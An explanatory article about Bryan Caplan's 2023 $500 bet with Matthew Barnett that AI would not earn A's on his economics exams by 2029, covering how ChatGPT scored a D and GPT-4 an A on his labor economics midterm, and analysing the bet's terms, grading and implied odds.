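# Bryan Caplan's 2023 bet that AI would not earn A's on his economics exams

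## The bet in brief: who made it, when, and how it stands

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet $500 that no artificial intelligence would earn A's on his undergraduate exams by 30 January 2029. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, took the other side. Caplan had just given one of his midterms to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched about six weeks earlier, and graded its answers a D. For Barnett to win, an AI must get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, and Caplan does the grading.

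In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, which got an A on the same midterm. Caplan changed his mind about the technology and said he would probably lose. But he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "I'm not conceding the bet," because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

When The Guardian interviewed Caplan for *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), GPT-4 had taken two of his midterms, but nobody had run the six-exam test that the two men had agreed on. The interviewer nevertheless told him that an AI had already earned A's on five of the six exams.

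A bet is resolved when it is officially settled under its own terms. A bettor concedes when he publicly states that he has lost, not merely that he expects to lose. Concession normally follows resolution. For example, in Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, payment and "public concession" are due within three months of an unambiguous resolution (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). A bettor can also concede early, once he sees no way left to win. In the spring of 2023 Caplan revised his forecast, but he did not concede and the bet was not resolved.

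### The people and the two models

Caplan blogged for the economics site EconLog from 2005 to 2022, then moved to his own blog, *Bet On It*, where he published both the exam results and the bet. He is openly libertarian, and in his books he argues for positions that most people find extreme, including open borders and deep cuts in education spending. *The Case Against Education* (2018) argues that much of higher education is an inefficient way to build skills, which makes exam grades a slightly odd thing for him to bet on. A reader commenting on the bet used this argument against him, joking that studies find little overlap between what AIs do in school and what they need on the job.

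Two of Caplan's fellow economists at George Mason prompted the test. Tyler Cowen had been sending him many emails praising ChatGPT. Alex Tabarrok went further, making the testable claim that existing AIs could already outperform most of the department's economics students. Under the bet's terms, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam is flawed or a grade is unfair.

Barnett has a degree in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and Epoch AI now lists him as a former employee. He had no connection with the original test, but he read about the D and thought Caplan had drawn the wrong lesson from it.

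ChatGPT and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Their makers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The ChatGPT that got the D in January 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. OpenAI soon offered GPT-4 inside ChatGPT as well, so press reports from that spring sometimes call both models "ChatGPT". Neither model had any special preparation for Caplan's course. Each received the exam questions as text and wrote its answers.

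### Why Caplan bets in public

Caplan has made public bets for about two decades, on subjects from elections to college attendance. When he opened the new blog, he argued in *What's In the Name?* that bets turn vague talk into precise statements and show how far two people really disagree. He also called a long betting record one of the best ways to judge whether to believe a thinker. He admitted that this point was easy to dismiss as self-serving, since he had won all 23 of his settled bets, but noted that he had defended betting long before he had that record.

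Ten years earlier, Caplan (2012) had turned the practice into a code, *The Bettor's Oath*, modeled on the Night's Watch oath in *Game of Thrones*. The tone is half joking, and the text ends with a 3% probability that something in it is wrong, but the commitments are serious. Caplan promises to bet on, refine or recant any statement of his that someone challenges, and to assign a probability whenever anyone asks for one. He must declare any reservations about a bet when he makes it, and if he loses he must admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest that he was "really right". Caplan (2020) later shortened this to a promise to bet on, or retract, any public statement.

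A reader called Philo raised a good objection under the original post. On almost any subject, somebody knows more than Caplan does, and an open offer to bet will attract those people to bet against the opinions they know are mistaken. Economists call this adverse selection. Another reader replied that this danger is the point, since it teaches people to keep quiet on subjects where they couldn't bet against the experts. Both comments fit what happened in 2023 fairly well, since Caplan had made a confident public judgment about AI and the man who bet against it studied AI trends for a living.

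Caplan's statement "I'm not conceding the bet" was consistent with the Oath, which obliges him to admit defeat when he loses. He had not yet lost. The Oath also required him to bet on his earlier opinion of ChatGPT, refine it or withdraw it, and he largely withdrew it after GPT-4 earned an A. He would break the Oath if he lost in 2029 and only then complained that exam grades were a poor measure of AI.

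Everything Caplan wrote on the subject also draws on the idea of a base rate. A base rate is how often things of a given kind have turned out a certain way in the past, used as a starting probability for the next case. If nine in ten new restaurants close within some period, a forecaster who knows nothing else about a new restaurant should start from a 90% chance that it will close in that time too. Caplan's introduction to his blog ends with the advice never to forget base rates, and his case against AI began with his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. By that estimate, ChatGPT had at most a 5% chance of deserving its reputation before he graded any of its answers.

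### The sequence of events

- December 2022. Caplan, who was travelling for most of the month, expected ChatGPT to earn a C-, the grade he normally gives to students who repeat relevant slogans with little sign of understanding. He published this prediction only in January, together with the result, so it rests on his word.

- 9 January 2023. Caplan, in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, reported a score of 31 out of 100 on his Fall 2022 midterm in Labor Economics. He took the result as a refutation of Tabarrok's claim and as a sign that enthusiasts were showing off only the best output. The date comes from Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, which also recounts what followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Caplan that he was behaving like someone who sees a horse play chess and is unimpressed because it wins only three games in ten. For most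 of Aaronson's life, a program that could get a D on such an exam would have been science fiction. Caplan granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" but said he could not get excited about it for now.

- Later in January 2023. Barnett shared Aaronson's view. Ten years earlier, he pointed out, language models could seldom produce even a coherent answer to an economics question, so a D was evidence of very fast progress. Caplan was judging the level that AI had reached, and Barnett was looking at how quickly it had got there. He challenged Caplan to a bet on future exams. Caplan accepted, and Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms and confirmed that Barnett had already paid his $500 in advance.

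- 14 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4. Within days Barnett gave it the 2022 midterm, allowed it one attempt at each question and graded the answers himself, imitating Caplan's strictness as best he could. He arrived at an A. He did not declare victory. The margin was not huge, he wrote, and he was not yet sure that current AI was good enough to win the bet, though with nearly six years left he felt good about his side of it.

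- Between 14 March and 3 April 2023. Collin Gray, a reader of *Bet On It*, ran the same midterm through GPT-4 again, and this time Caplan did the grading. He too gave it an A. This is the post with the refusal to concede. Caplan wrote in it that three months had passed, which was a little generous to himself: the D was at most twelve weeks old, and the bet was younger than that.

- 3 April 2023. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, described a further trial, again with Gray's help. He wanted to know whether GPT-4 had been lucky, or had seen more training text than its makers admitted, so he used the first midterm from a course that he had never taught before, Economics 309. GPT-4 got an A and the highest score in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan concluded. (The exam as he printed it carries the heading "Fall 2023", which must be a slip, given the date of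 the post.)

- 6 April 2023. The Guardian published its interview. Caplan called it "a reasonable forecast" that he would lose and said that he was just hoping to get lucky.

- Summer 2023. Caplan and Barnett made a second wager, on world economic growth, with stakes tied to stock prices on 27 July. Barnett "seems likely to beat me on our current AI bet", wrote Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*. The wording treats the exam bet as still running.

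- 21 March 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a set of questions about Caplan's wagers. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he had logged more than 20 public bets and had "yet to lose a single one". In its announcement of the series Metaculus described the winning streak as unbroken "for now". A year after GPT-4's first A, then, the bet with Barnett did not count as a loss.

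- February 2025. Another Metaculus question, open since November 2020, was still waiting for an answer: Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020). A concession to Barnett would have settled it. The median guess of its 34 forecasters was January 2025, a date that had just gone by. Traders on the prediction market Manifold meanwhile gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the exam bet, a figure that appears among the related questions on the page for another of Barnett's wagers, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

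As of December 2026, the deadline is a little over two years away, and no resolution or concession is known. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and ended developers' access to it on 23 October 2026. This does not affect Barnett's chances, because he may choose any AI for the test. The exams will be the six midterms Caplan has set most recently when the test takes place, so the two A's from 2023 do not count towards the five Barnett needs, though they are strong evidence about who will win.

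## The 2022 midterm: how ChatGPT got a D and GPT-4 an A

### The exam and the curve

The 2022 midterm covers roughly half a semester of labor economics, the study of wages, jobs and workers. The course outline, George Mason University's *ECON 321*, lists labor supply and demand, regulation and unions, immigration, and human capital (skills and education seen as an investment) for the first seven weeks. The midterm has questions on all of these except unions. Caplan gives exams a lot of weight in his teaching. In a later microeconomics syllabus, two midterms and a final make up 85% of the grade, and he no longer collects homework, "due to the prevalence of AI".

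The exam has two parts. In the first, students mark six statements true or false and explain each answer in two or three sentences. Each statement is worth 10 points, 2 for the verdict and 8 for the explanation. The second part has two short-answer questions, each worth 20 points and answered in four to six sentences. A student who guessed every verdict at random and wrote nothing else would average about 6 points out of 100.

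Caplan converted points into letter grades using a curve he had already set from his students' results. An A starts at 60 points, a B at 45, a C at 35 and a D at 25, and anything lower is an F. These cutoffs are low compared with many American courses, where 60% is barely a pass, but Caplan is a severe marker who deducts points from a correct answer if it leaves out a step he was looking for. One statement on the exam concerns economist Steven Landsburg's claim that even someone who ignores the "most obvious beneficiaries" of open borders can conclude that they are a good thing. ChatGPT correctly identified these beneficiaries as foreign workers, not highly skilled Americans. Caplan gave it 6 out of 10 because it had not added that everyone else gains from immigration too.

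With marking like this, even good students score far below 100. (On the new midterm, the cutoff for an A was even lower, at 50 points out of 90.) GPT-4's 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. ChatGPT's 31 was four points short of a C, so Caplan's forecast of a C- was fairly close.

Caplan's one allowance was to take no points off for omitting the diagram that the minimum-wage question calls for, since neither model could draw one. ChatGPT still began its answer "As shown in the diagram above", though it had provided no diagram. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't draw and described the axes and curves in words.

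### Where GPT-4 gained its 42 points

Caplan published a mark and a reason for every answer from both models.

| Question | Maximum | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Licensing of car mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Landsburg on open borders | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Credit markets and staying in school | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
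| IQ and the return to college | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Short answer: inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| Short answer: steel, meals and immigration | 20 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **31 (D)** | **73 (A)** | **42** |

GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on every question, gaining 42 points in total. Of those, 19 came from the two short answers and 12 from the two questions about what a particular author had written. Only 11 came from the remaining four true-or-false questions, which call for economic reasoning. GPT-4 scored 21 out of 40 on those four, a rate that would earn a B over a whole exam.

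Better verdicts account for very little of the improvement. ChatGPT got two of the six right, fewer than the three expected from guessing, and GPT-4 got four. The two extra correct verdicts added 4 points, and better explanations added the other 38.

Among the true-or-false questions, GPT-4 improved most over ChatGPT on the one about Paul Krugman's essay *The Accidental Theorist*. Krugman imagines an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns, and uses it to argue that an industry that becomes more productive may employ fewer people, while other industries employ more and living standards rise overall. Caplan's statement was that Krugman considers the lost jobs a market failure that justifies regulation. ChatGPT agreed, the opposite of Krugman's view. GPT-4 disagreed and said the job losses were a natural result of technological progress and didn't require government intervention. Caplan gave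 full marks to this answer and to GPT-4's answer on Landsburg.

GPT-4 improved much less on the question about blackouts. The statement was that if a country's workplaces start to lose power periodically, the total demand for labor will fall but some workers will benefit. In the textbook model, an employer will pay a worker up to the value of what that worker adds, which is the extra output multiplied by its price. Blackouts reduce output per worker, so workers across the economy become less valuable to employers. But in a single industry, the price may rise by more than output falls if customers keep buying nearly as much. If each worker produces 10% less and the price rises by 20%, the value of the worker's output is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was, and the worker is better off. Caplan's example is electrical repairmen. ChatGPT had the right verdict but did not connect the fall in demand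 to productivity. GPT-4 made that connection but suggested that the workers who benefit are those who get shorter hours.

ChatGPT's explanations could contradict its verdicts, as the two questions about education show. One of them was the statement that students with higher IQs are more likely to finish college but that this does not affect their expected rate of return. This is false because the expected return depends on the chance of finishing as well as on what the degree pays. ChatGPT answered "True", but then wrote that the expected return takes into account the probability of completing college. Caplan commented that real students make such mistakes too. GPT-4 got this question nearly right and lost 2 points for not spelling out the logic.

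In the other, harder education question, Caplan asks whether a typical selfish person would be more eager to stay in school on learning that credit markets work badly, but no more eager on learning that education has large externalities, meaning effects on other people. He considers this true. Students have little to offer a lender as security, so many who would profit from more schooling cannot borrow to pay for it. Graduates therefore remain scarce, and the return on education stays above the return on ordinary investments. Someone who learns this has a new reason to stay in school. A selfish student ignores effects on others. ChatGPT's explanation accepted both halves of the claim, but it answered "False". GPT-4 gave a consistent but mistaken answer, that the student would be less eager because bad credit markets make loans harder to get. Caplan replied that students already know how hard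 it is for them to pay for school. They learn from the evidence that many others face the same obstacle, which raises the payoff for those who overcome it.

A reader of Caplan's post on GPT-4 blamed the exam's format for some of the errors. A language model writes its answer from left to right, and any thinking it does in words has to appear in that text, so if it must begin with "True" or "False", it commits to a verdict before writing any reasoning. The reader recommended asking for the relevant points first and the verdict last. The format would explain ChatGPT's contradictions quite well, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4's two wrong verdicts, where the reasoning was also wrong and supported the verdict.

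### Licensing the mechanics

Both models failed the question on car mechanics, although it needs only the most basic tool in economics. The question was whether mechanics' wages would definitely rise if the government started licensing mechanics and the licenses did not improve the quality of their work, and Caplan's answer is yes.

The supply curve gives the number of mechanics willing to work at each wage, and the demand curve gives the number that customers want to hire. The wage settles where the two numbers are equal. Suppose that in some town this happens at $30 an hour, with 100 mechanics at work. If the wage rose by $5, ten more people would want to work as mechanics, and customers would want to hire ten fewer.

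Now the town requires a license, and the cost and trouble of getting one keep 20 people out of the trade at any given wage. At $30, only 80 mechanics are available, but customers still want 100 because the quality of the work hasn't changed. Customers compete for the remaining mechanics and push the wage up. At $35, ten more mechanics are willing to work and customers want ten fewer, so the market settles at 90 mechanics. If licensing had improved quality, customers would have wanted more mechanics at each wage, and pay would have risen further.

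ChatGPT wrote that wages might stay the same, or even fall if licensing increased the supply of mechanics. Licensing reduces the supply, and Caplan gave the answer 0 out of 10. GPT-4 got 3 out of 10. It correctly wrote that licenses restrict supply by creating barriers to entry, but added that consumers might refuse to pay more for the same quality. Some will refuse, and in the example they drop out of the market as the price rises from $30 to $35. The rest pay the higher price because their cars need repairing and there are fewer mechanics. The demand curve already includes consumers' reluctance to pay, so that reluctance can't also cancel the price increase.

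GPT-4's main argument would be a mistake even with a milder word than "definitely", which some readers thought too strong for any economic prediction. On the new midterm, which Caplan published a little later, the model wrote that licensing can reduce competition and increase costs for consumers, but it had failed to apply this idea to the mechanics.

### Inflation and the minimum wage

GPT-4 gained the most, 11 points, on a short-answer question about inflation. Caplan asked what had happened to the real U.S. minimum wage between 2019 and 2022, and what would eventually happen to low-skilled workers if high inflation continued and the federal government never raised the minimum wage.

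A real wage is a wage measured by what it can buy. Suppose the legal minimum stays at $10 an hour while prices rise by 25%. A worker on the minimum can then buy only what $8 used to buy, so the real minimum wage has fallen by a fifth.

The minimum wage is a price floor, a legal limit below which a price may not go. It makes a difference only when it is above the wage that the market would reach by itself. Here is an invented labor market, with wages in constant dollars:

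| Real wage | Workers that employers want | People who want a job | People left without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| $9 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| $8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At a minimum wage of $10, employers hire 80 people and another 40 look for work without finding it. When inflation lowers the real minimum to $9, employers hire 90 and the number who can't find work falls to 20. At $8, everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. If inflation continues, the real minimum falls below the market wage and has no effect. Caplan says in his model answer that inflation has by then effectively abolished the minimum wage.

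The 80 low-skilled workers who had jobs at $10 are worse off because they now earn $8. The 20 who have found work are better off, and in Caplan's account so are consumers, employers, investors and anyone who wants basic job training. Economists still dispute how many jobs actual minimum wages destroy, but answering the midterm question required working through the standard model.

The demand curve is the whole table of wages and numbers of workers, and it stays the same while inflation moves the market from the top row to the bottom one. Economists therefore say that the quantity of labor demanded has risen from 80 to 100, but that demand has not changed. They say "a change in demand" only when employers want a different number of workers at the same wage, for example because customers have started buying more of what the workers make.

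ChatGPT recognized that the real minimum wage would fall, which earned it 6 points. It then wrote that cheaper labor would reduce demand for low-skilled workers, who might lose their jobs to "cheaper labor". Caplan called the rest of the answer "almost all nonsense", which seems fair, since the low-skilled workers are themselves the cheaper labor. GPT-4 got the direction right, writing that the workers' pay would lose purchasing power but that employers might hire more of them, and that the overall effect depends on the balance between the two. It lost 3 of the 20 points for writing that demand, rather than the quantity demanded, might increase. Caplan nearly deducted 2 more because it left out employers and investors, then noticed that he hadn't asked about them.

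Human students often confuse demand with quantity demanded. In Econlib's *a chat on supply and demand*, from February 2023, the economist Scott Sumner described asking ChatGPT what happens to oil consumption if the price of oil rises, a question that students usually get wrong. The answer depends on why the price rose. If a war has cut off supplies, people will consume less, but if a boom has raised demand, consumption will rise along with the price. ChatGPT gave a definite answer. When Sumner specified that the market was in equilibrium, so that the amounts produced and consumed had to match, it said they would move in opposite directions. Sumner, who had taught for 35 years, found that he could predict its mistakes because his students had made the same ones.

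### Steel and meals

The last question is about why immigration can make a country's natives more productive. Caplan has students assume that in an hour, an American can produce 7 units of steel or 3 meals, and a Mexican can produce 1 unit of steel or 2 meals. Students must give a simple example in which Mexican immigration effectively raises American workers' productivity, and explain why this is important.

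The American is better at both jobs, but Americans can still gain because an hour spent cooking is an hour not spent making steel. Economists call what a person gives up in this way the opportunity cost.

| | Cost of one meal | Cost of one unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| American | 7/3, or about 2.33 steel | 3/7, or about 0.43 meals |
| Mexican | 1/2, or 0.5 steel | 2 meals |

The American gives up more than four times as much steel to make a meal as the Mexican does. The Mexican therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, meaning a lower opportunity cost, even though the American can cook faster, and the American has a comparative advantage in steel. Both can gain from specializing and trading if a meal trades for between 0.5 and 2.33 units of steel.

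Caplan's model answer uses a price of one unit of steel per meal. An American who spends one hour on each job ends up with 7 units of steel and 3 meals. An American who makes steel for both hours produces 14 units and can trade 3 of them for 3 meals, leaving 11 units of steel and 3 meals. Specializing and trading therefore gives the American 4 more units of steel for the same two hours of work, without producing either good any faster.

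The Mexican gains too, though Caplan leaves this out. Cooking the 3 meals takes an hour and a half, and trading them brings in 3 units of steel that would have taken three hours to make.

Immigration is relevant because most services, including restaurant meals, haircuts and childcare, need a worker near the customer, whereas goods like steel can cross a border without the people who made them. Caplan puts services at 80% of employment in modern economies. If service workers can't move between countries, most of the possible gains from trade never happen, however freely goods can move.

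ChatGPT reached the right division of labor for the wrong reason. It argued that Americans should make steel because they produce more of it per hour than Mexicans do, which is an absolute advantage. Americans also produce more meals per hour, so by the same reasoning they should cook the meals too. ChatGPT gave no worked example, mentioned vaguely that services contribute to economic growth, and got 7 out of 20.

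GPT-4 did supply an example. One American and one Mexican each work for an hour. If both divide the hour equally between the two jobs, they produce 4 units of steel and 2.5 meals in total. If each does only one job, they produce 7 units of steel and 2 meals. GPT-4 presented this as a gain in productivity, but the number of meals falls. Three extra units of steel are probably worth half a meal, and at Caplan's price they certainly are, but GPT-4 never mentioned a price. Without one, the example does not prove that the two workers together have become more productive.

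A small change repairs it. Let the Mexican cook for the whole hour, and let the American spend 5/6 of the hour on steel and the remaining ten minutes cooking:

| | Steel | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Both divide the hour equally | 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Each does only one job (GPT-4's example) | 7 + 0 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| American spends 5/6 of the hour on steel | 5.83 + 0 = 5.83 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

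In the repaired version, the pair have as many meals as before and 1.83 more units of steel, so they gain whatever the relative price of meals and steel.

Caplan did not mention the missing half meal. He took off 5 points, all for the part about services, because GPT-4 called them a significant part of the economy but did not say that they make up a large majority of jobs or that most of them cannot be traded internationally without immigration. He also did not penalize GPT-4's opening claim that Mexican workers are more productive at making meals, which his own numbers contradict. A score of 15 out of 20 was rather lenient for a grader with his reputation. However, GPT-4 finished 13 points above the cutoff for an A, so it would have kept the grade even if he had deducted another 5 or 10 points for the arithmetic.

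### Was a D impressive?

Before GPT-4 appeared, people disagreed about what ChatGPT's 31 points meant. The score strengthened Caplan's suspicion that enthusiasts were cherry-picking. He had already seen DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, fail to draw even simple panels for his next graphic novel. He did admire ChatGPT's versatility, since it would attempt almost any question and "Most humans dodge most questions." But he considered grading his own exam more informative than all the fan posts he had seen, and in the post announcing the bet he wrote that AI fandom looked to him like "mass hysteria".

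Caplan had a point about cherry-picking, and one of his critics, Aaronson, had already half admitted it. Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI, so he was defending his employer's product. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), he read out a rather good poem by GPT-3 and said that you often have to run the model several times and take the best result. He also guessed that GPT's essays would get at least a B in most courses. To test claims like these, Caplan sensibly used an existing exam, with a key and a curve, and published every answer. ChatGPT did worse on it than Aaronson's guess, Tabarrok's claim and even Caplan's own forecast suggested.

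In the exchange that Barnett quotes, Aaronson compared ChatGPT to the chess-playing horse and added that a D was especially striking given how strictly Caplan grades. Caplan replied that some software, such as Google, was already miraculous, but that ChatGPT wasn't, for now. He said he would be "taking victory laps" if one of his children had written it.

Caplan and Aaronson agreed about how good the answers were but judged them by different standards. Caplan asked whether the software was useful, and a student who wants help with labor economics has no use for a tutor who gets a D. Aaronson asked how surprising it was that a program could do this at all. Both questions are reasonable, and someone could easily think the program was very surprising but not useful.

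They disagreed about what to expect next. The D would be a good guide to future grades if ChatGPT's errors were a fixed limitation of programs of its kind, but not if each new model tended to correct the errors of the one before. In his lecture, two months before Caplan's test, Aaronson had given evidence that new models did correct earlier errors. Skeptics liked to collect common-sense questions that the models got wrong. GPT-3, for example, was confident that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race. But GPT-3 often correctly answered questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, and GPT-3.5 often correctly answered those that GPT-3 had got wrong. Aaronson therefore thought it "extremely risky" to rest a case against AI on such examples. He did not claim to know how long the improvement would last, and he listed a possible shortage of training text as a serious reason it might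 stop.

The errors also gave some reason to expect progress. On Filan's AI safety podcast (2023), Aaronson said that GPT made the kind of mathematical mistakes he had seen in a thousand exams he had graded, including taking an unjustified step with cheerful confidence. He thought the models were developing much as a human student does. ChatGPT's midterm answers fit this description well, because students also confuse absolute with comparative advantage, and demand with quantity demanded, and many later stop doing so. This is only an analogy, since a program could make a student's mistakes without ever learning to avoid them.

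The letter grade is also debatable. In the Econlib post, Sumner called ChatGPT a B student based on answers he considered hopelessly confused. One of his readers, evidently another teacher, would have given it a C at best, and another thought it deserved an F. Caplan's students had also spent weeks listening to him explain what he considered important, while ChatGPT had only the questions. A retired civil engineer who tried to answer them was fairly sure the AI had done better than he had, though he thought he would have done much better if he had attended the classes.

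GPT-4's result answered the question about the next model within three months, at least for this exam. It scored higher than its predecessor on all eight questions and made fewer errors, though they were still the kind a student makes. Aaronson enjoyed the result. In *On overexcitable children* (March 2023), he had imagined the Wright brothers flying over a cornfield while the local parents explain to their children why the airplane is only a toy. After Caplan announced the A, Aaronson added a prediction that other skeptics would come round one at a time, each after seeing an AI do well at a task they had personally designed and cared about.

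## The terms of the bet and the odds they imply

Caplan and Barnett turned their argument about the D into a contract of about 200 words, which Caplan published when he announced the bet. The two had met through a blog post, but the contract is careful, and most of its clauses deal with obvious ways one of them could cheat or disappoint the other. The wording about money is much less clear, and depending on how it is read, Barnett accepted anything from a fair bet to a certain loss.

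### The exams and the AI

By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give an AI his six most recent midterms, so neither man can pick exams that suit him. This requirement also reduces the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes test questions or answers. Caplan had already put the 2022 midterm online with his model answers, so any later model might have learned from them. A midterm he sets in 2028 is a safer test, as long as he doesn't publish the answers first.

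However, Caplan will write those future exams himself. One reader asked why Barnett had agreed to this instead of using six existing midterms, which could not change, since AI might force professors to change their midterms by 2028. A professor can write an economics exam that a strong model fails. In April 2023 Steven Landsburg, the economist whose remark on open borders appears in the 2022 midterm, had a reader give GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in Landsburg's second-year course at the University of Rochester. The model scored 4 points out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

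Harder exams would help Caplan less than Landsburg's result suggests, because Caplan grades on a curve. If his students also do badly, the cutoff for an A falls. He would need questions that are harder for an AI than for students who have attended his lectures. One reader thought he could partly achieve this by dropping questions about what a particular author had argued, on which GPT-4 had earned full marks. To that reader, a dollar payable only if Caplan won was worth up to 20 cents, or up to 30 cents if Caplan changed his exams this way. The bet also isn't limited to undergraduate courses, so a graduate midterm would count.

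Barnett chooses the AI, which avoids an argument in 2029 about which model is best and prevents Caplan from picking a weak one. The terms don't limit his choice, so they don't forbid training an AI on Caplan's lectures and old midterms, which another reader asked about. They also don't specify whether the AI may search the web. That could matter a good deal, because Caplan publishes his opinions online, and two of the six questions on the new midterm ask how "Caplan" explains or defends something.

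The AI may take each exam only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. GPT-4 did this on the 2022 midterm question about credit markets and staying in school. When Barnett gave it the question, it answered "True" and explained why, much as Caplan's key does. In Gray's run it answered "False", and Caplan gave it 4 out of 10. With unlimited attempts, Barnett could have kept the better answer, which is the cherry-picking Caplan suspected AI enthusiasts of. The rule doesn't cover an AI that privately drafts several answers and submits one.

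The rule also seems to give Barnett only one test. He may hold it early, since the deadline is "by" January 2029, but the natural reading is that if his chosen AI fails in 2027, he can't try again with a better one in 2028. So he has good reason to wait while the models improve.

### Grading and appeals

Caplan grades the AI's answers as if they came from one of his students, so one of the two bettors decides who wins. He also knows which answers are the AI's. In January he had admitted that his grading of ChatGPT "isn't double-blind", and several readers suggested mixing the AI's answers in with student papers, but the terms don't require this. Caplan also judges his later bet with Karnofsky. He noted that its terms "make me the judge in my own case" and said he was humbled by the trust. That contract has three backup adjudicators, starting with Tabarrok.

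The same grading scale must also apply to the AI and the students, which protects Barnett from a special standard for machines. But the scale depends on how the students do. The cutoff for an A will rise if the students of 2028 learn more with AI tutors or cheat with AI during the exam, and it will fall if they let AI do their studying and learn less.

GPT-4 placed fourth on the 2022 midterm, so it would not have earned an A if Caplan had given A's only to the top three students. On the new midterm, Caplan gave GPT-4 the top score, 74 out of 90, so it would have earned an A under any curve that awarded at least one. Barnett is therefore safest choosing an AI that outscores every student, though this is harder if some students secretly submit answers from an equally good AI.

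Under the bet's terms, an A- counts as an A. Neither of the curves Caplan published has an A- band, and on both, the B range ends one point below the start of the A range. The clause may make no difference, but it prevents a dispute if he later uses a finer scale.

If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist whom both men accept. Tabarrok works in Caplan's department, but his confidence in AI helped prompt the original test, so it is hard to guess which side he would favor. Whoever hears the appeal can't change a grade and can only replace the exam with the next most recent midterm, which Caplan also grades. Caplan can't appeal. That is reasonable for most disputes, since he does the grading, but it leaves him without a remedy if an exam and its answers turn out to have already been online.

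Tabarrok can replace up to four exams. If he excludes a fifth, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back. This limit keeps the process from going back through decades of old midterms. The penalty for Caplan is mild, though, because even if he had graded five exams unfairly, he would only have to return money he had held for years.

If death or incapacity prevents either man from carrying out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500. This rule avoids the need to find a substitute who can grade like Caplan, but it disadvantages only Barnett, who would lose even if Caplan were the one who died and AIs had been getting A's for years. If there were a 3% chance of such an event over the six years, Barnett's chance of winning would be 97% of what it would otherwise have been. The two men chose a more even rule for their bet on economic growth that summer. Under the terms Caplan published, that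 bet is off if either of them dies before it resolves.

### What the $500 is worth

Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023, six years before the deadline. Caplan (2017) had prepaid an earlier bet for a different reason. He paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, in a bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world, so he had to be paid first. Caplan (2026) explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist pays the pessimist in advance and gets the money back, plus more, if the world survives.

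The exam bet doesn't have this problem, since either man could pay the other in 2029. Prepayment here protects Caplan from the risk that Barnett loses and doesn't pay, but it means Barnett has to trust Caplan to pay if Barnett wins.

Paying early has a cost, because $500 buys more in 2023 than in 2029. Caplan wrote that the terms "have been pre-adjusted to compensate Matthew for expected inflation", but he didn't explain which term he had adjusted or by how much. After GPT-4's first A, he consoled himself that "high inflation keeps eroding the real value of repayment". One reader had thought the bet was adjusted for inflation. Another replied that the two men had built inflation into the original odds so that they wouldn't need a correction at the end. A third asked whether it was then an even-odds bet at all, and thought Caplan should have stated the odds separately.

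The answer depends on how much Caplan pays if Barnett wins. For three possible amounts, the table below gives the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses money on average. It assumes inflation of 3% a year, which raises prices by 19% over six years. The last column gives Barnett's average gain in 2023 dollars if his chance of winning is 87.5%, the middle of the range that Caplan's later estimate implies.

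| Caplan's payment if Barnett wins | Value in 2023 dollars | Barnett's break-even probability | Barnett's average gain at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $419 | None: he loses either way | −$134 |
| $1,000 | $837 | 60% | +$233 |
| $1,194 ($1,000 adjusted for inflation) | $1,000 | 50% | +$375 |

Under the bet's literal wording, "Bryan owes Matthew $500" if the AI gets its A's. But Barnett has already paid Caplan $500, so winning would only return his own money after six years, without interest, and leave him no better off than if the bet were called off. The two men almost certainly meant that Caplan would return the stake and add $500 of his own, for a total of $1,000.

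With a $1,000 payment, Barnett needs a 60% chance of winning to break even after inflation, although the stakes are nominally even. He needs 67% if he could have earned 5% a year by investing the money. A payment of $1,194 would make the bet exactly even after inflation, but that is hard to reconcile with Caplan's remark about erosion, which implies a fixed sum in dollars.

Caplan may have compensated for inflation by making the exam conditions easier, for example by accepting five A's instead of six, or by counting an A-. The stakes could then stay at $500 each, and the terms would still be "pre-adjusted". This explanation fits the wording best, but it is a guess, because Caplan didn't publish the unadjusted terms.

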